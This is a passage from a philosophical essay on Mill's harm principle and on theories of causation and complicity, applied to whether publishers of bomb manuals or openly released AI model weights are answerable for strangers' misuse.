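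Mill's remark isn't conclusive either. When a commissioner took it as a recommendation to spy on men who visited brothels, Mill answered that he recommended no such thing, because "I do not recommend the Acts at all". He may only have meant that, in fairness, if the state insists on doing something wrong to women, it should at least do it to men too, which doesn't imply that he approved of doing it to anyone.

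Another of Mill's answers is harder to reconcile with Tunick's reading. A commissioner asked whether the legislature would be justified, for the sake of the innocent, in trying to stamp out the disease as it would any other plague. Mill replied that this depended very much on the chance of success, and that there would have to be "a very good prospect of complete extirpation". If he had thought society could never interfere with the women because they were not the proximate cause, the chance of success should not have mattered. He seems to be weighing a heavy burden against a doubtful benefit. But this was a brief reply to a hypothetical question, and he did not say that he would accept compulsory detention if it were certain to work.

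Saunders also argues that Mill had reasons unrelated to causation for preferring to act against the men. Mill thought the examinations much more degrading for women, and he feared that official checks on prostitutes would look like official approval of prostitution, whereas penalties for infected soldiers would express disapproval. He also objected to giving the police power over women on mere suspicion, because he thought we should always presume that people will abuse a power that is easy to abuse. Waldron stresses that the Acts burdened only women. Any of these reasons would explain why Mill opposed the Acts, even if he believed that the state may sometimes coerce people who are not the proximate cause of a harm.

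Tunick finds further support in Mill's opposition to licensing prostitution. Licensing would probably have reduced the spread of disease, but Mill opposed it because it would make an immoral practice look respectable. Tunick concludes that Mill cared more about moral progress than about reducing harm. Perhaps he did, but that doesn't count against Lyons. On the harm-prevention reading, society may coerce people to prevent harm but does not have to adopt every policy that would prevent some, so Mill could have held that view and still opposed licensing.

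Outside the testimony, Saunders points to the instigator of a tyrant's murder, the drunken policeman and the receivers of stolen goods. Mill was willing to act against each of them, although someone else commits the crime. Tunick could say that the policeman directly deprives people of protection he owes them, whatever burglars then do. That argument is harder to apply to the receivers, who only buy what thieves have already chosen to steal.

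### Three possible rules

Saunders does not conclude from this that Lyons was right, because Mill may have looked beyond the proximate cause while still requiring that a person contribute to the harm in some way. Saunders finds this position in a 1988 article by Samuel LaSelva, who suggested that a person need only be "part of the sequence of events that results in harm". LaSelva's reading is still a harm-causation reading, but it is much wider than Tunick's.

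Each of the three positions can be put as a rule in one sentence:

- Tunick's proximate-cause reading: society may coerce a person only if that person's conduct causes or risks harm to others without anyone else's intervening choice.
- LaSelva's sequence reading: society may coerce a person only if that person's conduct is part of a sequence of events that leads to harm to others.
- Lyons's harm-prevention reading: society may coerce a person only if doing so prevents harm to others, whoever causes it.

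Someone who meets one of these conditions is liable to coercion. Society may then consider coercing them, but that doesn't mean it should. The table applies the rules to the three publishers, after a stranger has freely misused what they published, and to someone who published nothing. It leaves aside any separate right to express opinions.

| Is this person liable to coercion? | Proximate-cause reading | Sequence reading | Harm-prevention reading |
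|---|---|---|---|
| The pamphleteer, after a reader attacks a landlord | No | Yes | Yes, if it prevents attacks |
| The manual-writer, after a reader builds a bomb | No | Yes | Yes, if it prevents bombings |
| The developer, after a user breaks into a hospital's network | No | Yes | Yes, if it prevents break-ins |
| Someone who published nothing and helped nobody | No | No | Yes, if it prevents harm |

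The proximate-cause reading still holds some publishers responsible. Suppose the manual-writer prints a recipe for a harmless cleaning fluid but carelessly gets a quantity wrong, and a reader who follows it gasses the family next door. The reader never chose to hurt anyone, so no intervening choice to do harm relieves the writer of responsibility. But when the harm comes from deliberate misuse, this reading exempts all three publishers, however dangerous the publication and however easily they could have foreseen the result.

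This makes Tunick's rule attractive to anyone who fears censorship, but the rule also protects some people few would want to protect. A man who sells break-in software to a gang, knowing which hospital it plans to attack, is no more the proximate cause of the attack than a developer who publicly releases a model the gang then uses, because the gang chooses freely in both cases. Treating the two alike does not fit well with what Mill wrote about receivers.

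Tunick leaves some room for milder measures. Mill never said how much pressure counts as the "exercise of power" that his principle limits, and Tunick suggests that fines, or rules about when and where people may do something, might not count. Tunick also accepts Mill's poison register, because trade is a social act that society may regulate. By the same reasoning, a state might require a developer to record who downloads a model's weights, but could not forbid the release. However, the law must enforce the register somehow, and punishing a shopkeeper who refuses to keep it would coerce someone who has poisoned nobody, which the proximate-cause reading was supposed to rule out.

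LaSelva's rule clearly covers the shopkeeper, since selling the poison is part of the sequence that ends in the murder. It also covers the pamphleteer, the manual-writer and the developer. Its drawback is that it covers many other people too. The sequence that leads to a bombing includes the printer of the manual, the mill that made the paper and the teacher who taught the bomber chemistry. Nobody wants to prosecute the teacher, but LaSelva's rule gives no reason not to. Excluding the teacher requires a further test, such as how much the person contributed or what he knew.

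Timing is also a problem, because a developer has to decide whether to release a model before anyone has misused it, whereas we can trace the sequence that led to a bomb after it has gone off. Saunders notes that any workable harm-causation rule must sometimes cover every act of a certain type, including the harmless ones. Applied this way, LaSelva's rule would let society act before a release if releasing such models tends to form part of a harmful sequence. A state would then need evidence about what similar models have led to, and there may be very little for a new kind of model.

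The harm-prevention reading limits the purposes for which a state may coerce people but not whom it may coerce, so it also covers people who contributed nothing to the harm. Some of the results are acceptable. Most people think a court may make a neighbour testify if she happened to see the bomber unloading chemicals, and LaSelva's rule has difficulty explaining why, unless her silence counts as part of a sequence leading to the next bombing. But the harm-prevention reading would also cover an engineer whom the government forces to spend a year repairing hospital networks, and the developer of the photograph-sorting model whom it prosecutes as a warning to others.

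Lyons's supporters can reply that punishing harmless people would do far more harm than good, since everybody would live in fear of being punished next. That is probably true in ordinary times, but a frightened government is likely to get this calculation wrong, and the people it punishes could appeal to no principle except that calculation. Tunick makes a similar point about the Acts, since the lawmakers who passed them presumably believed they were serving the general good. Brown's worry is therefore serious for publishing, where officials may be tempted to make an example of somebody long before they know which publications are dangerous.

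Lyons's harm-prevention reading protects publishers more than LaSelva's in one respect. Once thousands of people have downloaded a model's weights, punishing the developer won't recover the copies. Under Lyons's rule, the punishment would have to prevent some other harm, most obviously by deterring the next release. Under LaSelva's, the developer remains liable just for having been part of what happened, although Mill's stated purpose of preventing harm would still count against a punishment that achieved nothing.

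Mill's texts don't settle which rule he held. Saunders thinks Mill's language is so loose that hardly any interpretation fits everything he wrote, even within *On Liberty*. The proximate-cause reading has the most apparent counterexamples, including the register, the receivers and the letter to the officer. Choosing between LaSelva and Lyons is harder, because it depends on whether someone who merely fails to help is part of the sequence that leads to harm. Mill thought inaction could cause evil but never explained how.

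That uncertainty matters a good deal for the neighbour and the engineer, but less for the manual-writer and the developer. A stranger has actually used their work, so both rules allow society to consider coercing them. But both rules also allow it to consider coercing the mill that made the manual's paper. The bomber's free choice comes between the mill and the bombing just as it comes between the writer and the bombing, so if the writer is more answerable than the mill, it must be because of some other difference between them.

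## Does another person's free choice relieve the publisher of responsibility?

Under one well-known legal rule, neither the paper mill nor the manual-writer causes the bombing. H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré set out the rule in *Causation in the Law* (1959). If a second person commits a free, deliberate and informed act, intending to exploit what the first person did, the law normally treats the harm as the second person's doing. Lawyers say that such an act breaks the chain of causation. Tunick's use of proximate cause to interpret Mill rests on much the same idea.

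### The rule and its exceptions

In *Against Accomplice Liability*, Kaiserman (2021) describes a man who lights the fuse of a bomb outside his enemy's house and leaves. The wind blows the fuse out, but a passing arsonist relights it and the enemy dies. The enemy would have lived if the first man had stayed at home, but he is not guilty of murder, because the arsonist's choice comes between the first lighting of the fuse and the death.

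The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes between using the idea of a cause to explain how something happened and using it to decide how far people are responsible for it. Hart and Honoré's rule is about responsibility, so the first man's bomb can still help to explain the death. Similarly, a historian could list the manual among the causes of a bombing even if a judge ruled that its writer did not cause it.

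Britain's highest court applied the rule in *Kennedy (No 2)* (2007), where a man supplied heroin to another, who injected himself and died. The court held that the supplier had not caused the death, because the user was an informed adult who could have decided not to inject. Du Bois-Pedain (2021), in *Novus Actus and Beyond*, finds it strange to use an addict craving his next dose as a model of free choice.

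Hart and Honoré said only that the second person's act "normally" relieves the first of responsibility, and most of the exceptions follow from their requirement that the act be free and informed. A person forced to act by threats is not acting freely, and a person who fires a gun because a friend has assured him that it holds only blanks is not informed. The rule also doesn't protect partners who act together.

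Another exception applies when the first person had a duty to guard against exactly what the second person did. In *Stansbie v Troman* (1948), an English court made a decorator pay for valuables that a thief took from a house the decorator had left empty and unlocked. The thief acted freely, but the decorator had a duty to keep thieves out. If a developer has a similar duty to guard against misuse of a model, the misuser's free choice does not excuse the developer's failure to do so. But the exception does not establish who has such a duty. The decorator was looking after a customer's house, whereas a developer usually has no arrangement with the people a misuser might hurt.

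### Can one person cause another's free act?

Hart and Honoré's rule draws on the idea that an act controlled by one person's will cannot also be another person's doing. Feinberg rejected this idea in his 1966 essay "Causing Voluntary Actions". As du Bois-Pedain explains, Feinberg saw nothing mysterious in one person triggering another's voluntary act. If a trivial remark sets off a violent man, his own character explains most of what he does, and we treat the violence as his. If it takes extreme provocation to make a patient man violent, the violence is partly the doing of whoever provoked him, even though he chose it.

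In the English case *Wallace*, a woman poured acid over her sleeping former lover to disfigure him. He survived in constant pain, with no prospect of recovery, and asked doctors in Belgium to end his life, which they lawfully did. His request was informed and carefully considered, so Hart and Honoré's rule seems to relieve his attacker of responsibility for his death. The trial judge ruled she had no case to answer for murder. The Court of Appeal disagreed and said the jury should decide whether his suicide had been reasonably foreseeable. The jury convicted her only of causing grievous bodily harm with intent. Du Bois-Pedain thinks that on Feinberg's approach the attacker clearly caused his death, since only the ruin of his life could have driven such a resilient man to seek it.

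Feinberg asked how "expectable" the second person's act was instead of whether it was voluntary. The more expectable the act, the less likely it is to break the causal connection. Du Bois-Pedain takes expectable behaviour to cover both what people commonly do and what the first person had special reason to expect of the second.

Feinberg's principle of expectability gives more reason to hold the writer of a bomb manual responsible than his remarks about triggers do. The manual hardly triggers anything, because the bomber usually wants to kill before he opens it. His own character explains nearly everything he does, so the bombing is his doing. But if a million people read the manual, it may be quite expectable that one of them will use it, even though nobody could have expected it of that particular reader.

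Du Bois-Pedain also argues that it matters whether the first person intended the outcome. We excuse people for consequences they could not foresee, because those consequences gave them no reason to act differently. Someone trying to bring about a death already has good reason to stop, however unlikely the plan is to work.

Part of Hart and Honoré's rule survives these objections. Kaiserman suggests that when lawyers ask whether the chain is broken, they are asking whether the first person left the second with no reasonable alternative. A man who injures someone because a gunman will otherwise kill him has no reasonable alternative, but the reader of a manual can put it down. It would therefore be wrong to say that the manual's writer killed the people at the station, but the writer may still have contributed to their deaths and may be answerable for that.

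### How the law reaches helpers

If free choices break the chain of causation, someone who hands a murderer a knife doesn't cause the murder. The law punishes such helpers anyway, by treating them as accomplices. The standard account of why it does so comes from "Complicity, Cause and Blame", a 1985 article by the American legal scholar Sanford Kadish. Capps (2020), in *Accomplice Liability*, illustrates it with a case in which Alice pays Peter to take Violet's wallet and distracts Violet while he does it. If Alice had used a drone to take the wallet, she would have committed the theft herself. But Peter takes it voluntarily, so on Kadish's account the theft is his, and Alice is guilty of it because she helped.

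An accomplice's liability derives from another person's crime, but it also requires that the accomplice deliberately contributed to it. Bazargan-Forward (2017), in *Complicity*, contrasts this with vicarious liability, where someone answers for another person merely because of their relationship, as a commander may for a subordinate. If someone uses a published manual to carry out a bombing, the mill that supplied the manual's paper isn't an accomplice, because it didn't intend to contribute to the bombing, even though the manual needed its paper as much as the writer's words.

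Bazargan-Forward doubts that the law needs a separate idea of complicity in ordinary cases. Suppose I want an innocent man dead and ask a friend to kill him, thinking there is a 60 per cent chance that the friend will agree. Or suppose I build a machine to kill him that works 60 per cent of the time. Bazargan-Forward argues that if either plan succeeds, I am liable for the same reason, because in both cases I culpably acted in a way that caused his death. Kadish would reply that people, unlike machines, can always choose otherwise, so we can influence their acts but not cause them. Bazargan-Forward thinks this treats human choices as if they were outside the natural world.

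American states differ on what an accomplice must have intended or known. According to Capps, Missouri requires that the accomplice act with the purpose of promoting the crime, while Washington requires only knowledge that the act will promote it. California also requires purpose. In *Reckless Complicity*, Kadish (1997) describes a Californian who told two men about the contents and layout of his sister-in-law's home, knowing that they meant to burgle it. The state's supreme court reversed his conviction because the trial judge had told the jury that knowledge was enough.

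In that article, Kadish asked why the law punishes people who recklessly cause a death but not those who recklessly help someone else to cause one. He considered three possible reasons for requiring intention, two of which concern culpability and freedom of action. The first is that a helper should be as culpable as the crime requires. Kadish thought the law could ensure this by convicting reckless helpers only of crimes of recklessness, such as manslaughter. The second is that people could not go about their lawful business if they had to worry about everyone else's crimes. The British lawyer Glanville Williams feared, for instance, that taxi-drivers would become criminals merely for suspecting their passengers. Kadish answered that suspicion is not recklessness, which means consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustifiable risk, in gross departure from how a law-abiding person would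 behave. He was also willing to consider punishing only help that substantially facilitates a serious crime.

Kadish concluded that the real obstacle is the third reason, an ethic of individualism under which what other people do is their business. He found this ethic hard to defend rationally. If a driver with bald tyres skids on a mountain road and kills a hitchhiker, nobody blames the driver less because the accident also depended on rain, a sudden frost and a hitchhiker being in the way. Yet we tend to blame people less when an accident also depended on someone else's choice. Kadish suspected that this habit is a product of evolution, but warned that the law can't stray too far from what the public finds natural.

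Kadish's examples include a police officer who leaves a gun unattended in a playground in a high-crime area. Much like a publisher, the officer makes something dangerous available to anyone who comes along, without helping anyone in particular. Kadish noted that even New York's unusually broad law on facilitating crime would not cover this officer, because it applies only to people who give means or opportunity to someone they believe is probably planning a crime. The law also covers aid but not encouragement, apparently because punishing encouragement is more likely to deter people from lawful conduct. A manual gives aid through words, so it is unclear whether this reason for caution should protect it.

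Kadish opposed a general law against reckless complicity because he thought America already overused its criminal law. He preferred narrow statutes for cases where the need is compelling.

### Answering for one's own part

Kaiserman would abolish accomplice liability, which can be too harsh. In English law, someone who sells a gun to a man she knows is planning a murder is guilty of murder, although she neither killed anyone nor wanted a death. In an American case, a woman was guilty of theft for holding a thief's baby while he emptied a till. The law can also be too lenient. Suppose a woman gives a man a loaded gun, assures him that it holds blanks and urges him to frighten someone with it. He kills without meaning to, so he has committed no murder to which she could be an accomplice. The law can find her guilty of murder only by treating him as her tool.

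Kaiserman instead proposes a new crime of contributing to the causing of a harm. The gun-seller would be guilty of what she herself did, whatever the killer was guilty of, and her sentence would depend partly on how much she contributed.

To measure this, Kaiserman first identifies a group of events that were together enough to produce the harm, with none to spare. One event's contribution is the probability of the harm given that event, divided by the sum of the corresponding probabilities for every event in the group:

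contribution of event *i* = P(harm | event *i*) ÷ [P(harm | event 1) + … + P(harm | event *n*)]

All the probabilities here take the relevant background conditions as given. Suppose a bombing requires both a published manual and a determined bomber. If there is a 10 per cent chance that a determined bomber will turn up, the probability of a bombing given the manual is 0.1. If other manuals are easy to find, the probability of a bombing given a determined bomber might be 0.9. The manual's contribution is then 0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.9), or 10 per cent. If this were the only manual and had an even chance of being published, the probability given a determined bomber would fall to 0.5 and the manual's contribution would rise to about 17 per cent.

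Under this formula, if the only manual is published openly and has so many readers that a determined bomber is 90 per cent likely to be among them, its contribution becomes 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.5), or about 64 per cent. Kaiserman could still say that the bomber is more responsible, because setting off the bomb was enough by itself to cause the deaths. But the result depends on whether we use the chance that *some* reader will bomb *something* or the chance of this particular bombing, which was always tiny. Anyone using the formula against publishers would first have to settle which chance is the right one.

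Bazargan-Forward (2016), in *Accountability and Intervening Agency*, asks whether a person who causes harm acts worse by using someone else's help to do it. In one example, a man lends his car to a friend who he knows will use it in an illegal street race, and the friend hits a pedestrian. Both men raised the risk of the injury, but only the friend could determine whether the lender would contribute to it. By racing recklessly, the friend wronged the pedestrian. He also wronged the lender, because he used the lender's act for an end the lender did not want and exposed him to demands for compensation. The lender did not wrong the friend in any comparable way.

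Other things being equal, this asymmetry is a reason to hold the downstream person more accountable, but it does not excuse the upstream person. Bazargan-Forward imagines a lazy man who gets rid of his gun collection by throwing the guns from his car in a crime-ridden district, where a criminal picks one up and commits a murder. The criminal has wronged the man, but the man has no standing to complain. If the murder could be prevented only by doing serious but non-lethal harm to someone other than the criminal, it would be permissible to impose more harm on the man who threw the guns away than on a random bystander.

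Blomberg (2023), in *How to Be Morally Responsible for Another's Free Intentional Action*, argues that a person can be fully to blame for what someone else freely does. In one example, Stringer wants Mouzone dead. He knows that Mouzone murdered the partner of Omar, who thinks the death was an accident. Stringer tells Omar the truth, believing there is an 80 per cent chance that Omar will kill Mouzone, and Omar freely does so. Blomberg thinks Stringer is as blameworthy for the killing as if he had fired a gun at Mouzone with the same chance of success. Omar is fully to blame too, because blame isn't a fixed quantity to be divided between them.

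The example is uncomfortable for publishers because Stringer only told someone a true fact. Blomberg compares this to exposing an activist's identity online so that others will attack them. But the argument for full blame depends on Stringer's intention. Blomberg thinks that people who recklessly or negligently bring about another person's wrongdoing are also responsible for it, but not fully blameworthy.

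### Four versions of one publication

To compare these views, suppose a woman posts instructions for a bomb on her website, and a reader uses them to bomb a railway station. What she posts and what the reader does stay the same, but her state of mind varies:

- **She intends the crime.** She posts the instructions because she wants someone to bomb the station.
- **She knows of it.** The reader has written to tell her that he will bomb the station as soon as the instructions appear. She posts them anyway for her other readers.
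- **She foresees one.** She has heard from nobody, but realises that some unknown reader will probably use the instructions to hurt people.
- **She should have foreseen one.** The danger never occurs to her, though it would have occurred to any careful person.

The table shows what each view implies, leaving aside any special protection for speech. Kadish's row describes the doctrine he thought defensible in principle, not one he wanted legislatures to adopt.

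| View and question | Intends | Knows | Foresees | Should have foreseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hart and Honoré: did she cause the bombing? | Normally no | Normally no | Normally no | Normally no |
| American complicity law: is she an accomplice? | Yes | In some states | Generally no | Generally no |
| Kadish: could the law fairly punish her? | Yes | Yes | Yes, if she was reckless | No |
| Kaiserman: is she partly responsible? | Yes | Yes, but less culpable | Yes, but less culpable still | Yes, but least culpable |
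| Bazargan-Forward: may others make her bear costs to prevent or repair the harm? | Yes | Yes | Yes, if taking the risk was wrong | Yes, if she was negligent |
| Blomberg: how far is she to blame? | Fully | Left open | Less than fully | Less than fully |

The woman is answerable for intending the bombing on every view except Hart and Honoré's rule, which concerns only causation. The views diverge most in the third version, where she merely foresees a crime, and the fourth, where she should have foreseen one. Most open publication falls into these two versions, because someone who publishes to everyone seldom has a particular crime in mind or learns that one is planned. The developer of a widely used model will usually have considered the possibility of misuse, and so belongs in the third version. A hobbyist who uploads a modified model without considering what it can do may belong in the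 fourth.

A publisher with enough readers may be almost as sure that one of them will commit a crime as the woman who received the letter was. Williams thought it absurd to make someone an accomplice for being aware that a stranger might commit an offence. But the people at the station suffer the same harm whether or not she knew the bomber's name. The better reason for treating the two versions differently is that if she knows of one man's plan, she can call the police and delay posting until they have caught him, whereas she can avoid helping an unknown reader only by withholding the instructions from everyone, including the engineers who need them. Recklessness requires an "unjustifiable" risk, and whether hers was unjustifiable therefore depends on how valuable the instructions are to other readers.

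If the law punished only conscious risk-taking, developers would also have a reason not to test their models. A developer who learned from thorough testing that a model could attack hospital networks would be consciously taking a risk by releasing it, while one who released it untested would only be careless. A duty to test would remove the reason not to test, but it would be a duty to guard against other people's choices. Hart and Honoré's rule allows such a duty but does not establish one.

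### Blame, punishment and restriction

Part of the disagreement in the table is only apparent, because the theories concern different questions. Blomberg's is about whom we may fairly be angry with, while the law of complicity is about whom the state may convict. Blomberg accepts that the answers can differ. Even if Stringer is fully to blame, it may be good policy for courts to treat another person's free choice as breaking the chain of causation, because they cannot easily tell what someone like Stringer foresaw.

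The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also distinguishes legal responsibility from legal liability. Responsibility for a harm is only one condition of liability, which means having to pay compensation or undergo punishment. A court might find that the manual-writer was partly responsible for a bombing and still decide that prosecuting writers would do more harm than good.

Restricting someone's conduct can be justified without showing that they are to blame for a particular harm. In *Hughes*, a case that du Bois-Pedain discusses, a man without a licence or insurance was driving carefully when an overtired driver who had taken heroin swerved into his path and died. Prosecutors charged Hughes with causing death by driving while unlicensed and uninsured. The Supreme Court held that he had not caused the death in the relevant sense, because there was nothing wrong with the way he drove. But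 if the police had stopped him that morning, they could properly have kept him off the road because of the general risk from unlicensed and uninsured driving.

He was at least breaking the law. Mill's shopkeeper, who must record sales of poison, may have done nothing wrong, and neither has a traveller whom doctors quarantine because he might be carrying a dangerous disease. We can ask people to bear burdens like these without accusing them of anything, but their innocence is a reason to keep the burdens light and to compensate people for heavy ones.

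Hart and Honoré's rule is therefore much less useful to a publisher opposing a restriction than to one on trial for murder. A court can use it to decide whom to hold responsible after someone has chosen to do harm. Before a model is released, no one has yet made a choice that could break the causal chain, so a government can only estimate how likely such a choice is, how much harm it would do, and what everyone else would lose if the developer kept the weights private.

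## How did Feinberg decide when risky help may be forbidden?

In *Harm to Others* (1984), Feinberg held that the graver a possible harm, the less probable it has to be before the state may forbid conduct that risks it. He also held that the more valuable the conduct, the more risk it is reasonable to let people take.

Feinberg needed such rules because the harm principle alone gives a legislator little guidance. In *Harm to Self*, Feinberg (1986) summarised the earlier book and explained that the principle by itself may not show what to do about a harm that is minor, that is only moderately probable, or that the state can prevent only by damaging someone else's interests. He called the rules he added for these cases "mediating maxims".

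### Gravity, probability and value

Suppose the manual-writer has two manuscripts. The first explains how to make a stink bomb, and some schoolchild will almost certainly use it to empty a classroom. The second explains how to make a disease spread more easily. The chance that anyone will manage to use it is perhaps 1 in 10,000, but 50,000 people might die if someone did. By Feinberg's first rule, the second manuscript is a much better candidate for a ban, although its misuse is far less likely. A legislator could multiply the two figures to get an expected five deaths, but the rule does not require this. It allows a graver harm to justify a ban at a lower probability, but does not specify how much lower.

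The stink bomb probably does not warrant a law, because Feinberg's maxims include the old legal rule *de minimis*, which excludes trivial matters from the law.

The second rule matters if the disease manuscript is also useful to vaccine makers. Its value to them makes the risk more reasonable, which weakens the case for a ban. The writer's own interests count too, because Feinberg weighed "the interest in liberty" and offered ways to compare the importance of conflicting interests. An author's interest in publishing a book is real, but less important than a stranger's interest in staying alive.

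A long delay between the act and the injury makes no difference in principle. Feinberg thought that a person could wrongfully harm people who had not yet been conceived, by negligently starting a sequence of events that he might have known would injure someone later. So it would be no defense for the manual-writer that the first person to use the manual was a child when it came out, though it might be one that the manual led to injury only through that person's choice.

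Later writers have set out this sort of weighing more formally. Ferzan (2013), in *Prevention, Wrongdoing, and the Harm Principle's Breaking Point*, reviews *Crimes, Harms, and Wrongs* (2011), a book by the legal theorists Andrew Simester and Andreas von Hirsch, who describe a "Standard Harms Analysis" with three steps:

1. Consider how grave the eventual harm is and how likely. The graver and likelier it is, the stronger the case for making the conduct a crime.
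2. Weigh against this the social value of the conduct and how far a ban would intrude on people's choices.
3. Check whether a ban would violate certain fixed limits, such as rights to privacy or free expression.

Loss of liberty is one consideration among others in the second step, so a large enough danger can outweigh it, but a violation in the third step rules the ban out however great the danger.

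Simester and von Hirsch complain that Feinberg's analysis gives no idea of how much weight liberty should have. Ferzan cites a related criticism by Bernard Harcourt, who argued in 1999 that claims of harm had become so common that the harm principle no longer restrained anybody. An official who looks hard enough can find some chance of harm in almost any publication.

Feinberg conceded part of this. He wrote that his maxims save the principle from being vacuous but remove "all semblance of factual simplicity and normative neutrality". Two legislators could agree about every fact concerning the disease manuscript and still vote differently because one of them cares more about research. I doubt that any rule about risk could avoid this, but it means a publisher cannot tell from Feinberg's rules what the law will allow.

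### Conduct that is harmless in most hands

Feinberg used the term "aggregative harms" for conduct that is harmless in most instances but does serious damage taken as a whole. Most drinkers, for example, hurt nobody, but a minority drive home drunk or beat their families, and the total harm is large. He used "accumulative harms" for contributions that would be harmless alone but add up, as when exhaust from a million cars poisons a city's air. Open publication mostly raises the problem of aggregative harms, because the damage comes from a few misuses rather than from many small contributions. If a model is downloaded a million times, nearly all of the downloads do no harm, but one might be used to attack a hospital.

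For both problems, Feinberg looked for practical regulations that would avoid "blanket permission and blanket prohibition". A state can forbid driving after drinking, license alcohol sellers and ban sales to children, while leaving most drinkers alone. A middle course is harder to find for model weights that anyone can download.

Where there is no middle course, the state has to choose between allowing some harm and stopping many harmless people. Simester and von Hirsch defend laws that restrict harmless people, with speed limits as their main example. A racing driver may be safe at 80 miles an hour in a 55 zone. They give four reasons why he should obey the limit anyway, and Ferzan disputes all of them.

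They argue first that the legislature must forbid either too much or too little. Ferzan replies that weaker standards of proof would also catch more guilty people, and nobody thinks that this justifies convicting the innocent. Second, they say that people judge their own safety badly. Ferzan agrees, but does not see why the state must punish someone who judged correctly. Third, they say that a driver who benefits from everyone else's obedience is selfish to exempt himself. Ferzan replies that this assumes the law should apply to him, which is the point in dispute, and that selfishness is not the crime of speeding anyway. They rely most on the argument that other drivers expect everyone to keep to the limit, so breaking it becomes dangerous even for an expert. Ferzan accepts that this may be true on the roads, but points out that it does not apply to other laws, such as the age of consent.

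It doesn't carry over to publishing very well either. Suppose a law forbids releasing the weights of any model trained with more than a certain amount of computing power, and a developer exceeds that amount to train a model that can only translate poetry. Releasing it would not make anyone else's release more dangerous. The argument about bad judgement is stronger here than on the roads, since developers may not know everything their models can do and often have money at stake. But that problem can be addressed by having someone else check the model, and it doesn't justify banning the release if the check finds nothing.

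Ferzan thinks that even the best available law may not justify punishing a person everyone knows to be harmless, and that legislators should think harder about exceptions. They could easily write one for the poetry model, but it would not help the honest users of a dangerous model, who may be nearly all of its users. Unless someone can vet users individually, the state can keep the weights from the few who would misuse them only by keeping them from everyone. Such a ban burdens people who have done nothing to deserve it, so it has to be justified by the size of the danger and the lack of a milder rule.

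### Harm through a viewer or reader

Feinberg also uses the term "imitative harm" for harm that someone does by copying what another person did or showed, as when a viewer repeats an ingenious robbery depicted in a film. The film could both instigate and facilitate the crime. "Facilitation" and "accessory" are ordinary legal words. The later literature uses "remote harm" for harm at some distance from a person's conduct, but that term does not appear in Feinberg's own summary.

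Feinberg came closest to the problem of the publisher when he wrote about pornography in his second volume, *Offense to Others* (1985). Some feminists had argued that pornography incites men to rape. Feinberg wrote that he treated this argument "with respect", and he did not dismiss it on the ground that rapists choose to commit their crimes and most pornographers do not tell them to. He was sceptical about simple causal explanations of male sexual violence, but he accepted that a criminal ban might be justified on the ground of harm to others if better evidence accumulated. He found the argument that pornography defames women defective. He concluded that pornography is none of the state's business where it is neither a nuisance nor a threat to women's safety.

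On this view, a publisher who endorses no crime could still lose the freedom to publish because of what readers freely do, as one would expect from Feinberg's "Causing Voluntary Actions". But the view only allows for such a ban, and those who want one must provide the evidence for it.

Proving harm from a bomb manual would take different evidence from proving that pornography leads to rape. A researcher studying pornography has to show that it changed what some men wanted to do. For the manual, it would be enough to show that the bomber learned from it how to do something he couldn't do before. The police can sometimes infer this from the remains of the device, though they would still have to ask whether he could have found the same design elsewhere.

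Feinberg's treatment of failures to help also bears on publishers. Common-law countries have traditionally been reluctant to punish a passer-by who lets a stranger drown, partly because it is hard to draw a line between easy and difficult rescues. Feinberg replied that the law already contains many such lines and manages most of them. He thought that requiring people to help prevent harm is sometimes as reasonable as forbidding them to cause it, and that this is consistent with the harm principle because failing to act can itself cause harm. If the law may require a passer-by to throw a rope, it is hard to see why it could not require a developer to remove a dangerous ability from a model when doing so takes little effort. The case for requiring the developer to act is if anything clearer, because the developer is about to release the model, whereas the passer-by did not put the stranger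 in the water.

### Is a prediction enough?

Von Hirsch's main objection to this approach is about fair imputation, the requirement that it be fair to hold this particular person answerable for the harm. He wrote about it in *Extending the Harm Principle* (1996) and returned to it with Simester in *Crimes, Harms, and Wrongs*.

As Ferzan sets out their argument, Simester and von Hirsch start from the idea that convicting someone of a crime means publicly declaring that they did wrong. People have "a moral right not to be falsely censured as criminals", so the state may make conduct a crime only if it is wrongful as well as harmful. Simester and von Hirsch agree with Feinberg, and disagree with Tunick, that another person's free choice does not take conduct outside the harm principle. They think the free choice matters because it makes it harder to show that the first person did anything wrong.

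Suppose that every 10,000 copies of a locksmithing textbook lead, on average, to two burglaries. Under Feinberg's rules for risk, a legislator would weigh the burglaries against the book's value to locksmiths, and would very likely allow the book. Simester and von Hirsch would object to this weighing even if they agreed with the result. The burglary rate does not show that the author wronged the householders, because people are "distinctively responsible for the consequences of their own actions", and the burglars chose to commit the burglaries. If the author's freedom depends only on this weighing, a rise in burglaries could make her a criminal without any change in what she wrote or why.

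They also require that she be "normatively involved" in the later crime, which they explain with examples rather than a precise formula. Advocating a crime or giving advice on how to commit it counts as involvement, but doing something that others merely copy does not. That would protect the maker of the robbery film, at least if he only told a story, so imitative harm mostly ceases to be a ground for punishment.

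Simester and von Hirsch judge products by their "core function". Cars have legitimate uses, so the seller is not involved when a customer runs somebody over. They think a military flamethrower is different, because supplying a thing has an "expressive meaning as a facilitation of its use", and a flamethrower is for burning people. In borderline cases, they would also require that the supplier intend the product for criminal use.

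Baker reaches a similar position about begging in *The Moral Limits of Criminalizing Remote Harms*. According to the "broken windows" theory, criminals take minor disorder as a sign that nobody is policing an area, so a man who sits quietly with a cup may indirectly attract muggers. Some governments would therefore ban begging. Baker objects that this punishes the beggar for inadvertently influencing people who make their own decisions. To be normatively involved in someone else's crime, a person must knowingly assist it, intentionally encourage it, or underwrite it, which presumably means backing it in some way. Baker would allow an exception to fairness only when necessary to prevent extraordinarily grave harm, which does not include street crime.

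Ferzan thinks Simester and von Hirsch take too narrow a view of when one person may be responsible for what another does, and notes that existing law is inconsistent about this. Someone who knowingly helps a criminal without sharing his purpose often isn't liable under the law of complicity. Yet a well-trained gun owner who lives alone may face restrictions because somebody might steal the gun. The gun owner's position is much like a careful developer's, since in both cases the law would restrict a blameless person because strangers might misuse his property.

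### The publisher who endorses no crime

These tests give different results for a publisher who advocates nothing and wants nobody hurt.

Simester and von Hirsch's test is surprisingly strict with people who write manuals. Ferzan illustrates it with a person who gives advice on the best ways to poison someone, and takes that to be enough involvement for the state to act. A bomb-building manual is also advice, even though it goes to everyone at once. A toxicology textbook may contain most of the same facts as a poisoner's guide, but its advice is about keeping patients alive. The important factor seems to be what the text helps its readers do, and a statement that the author disapproves of murder would not change that.

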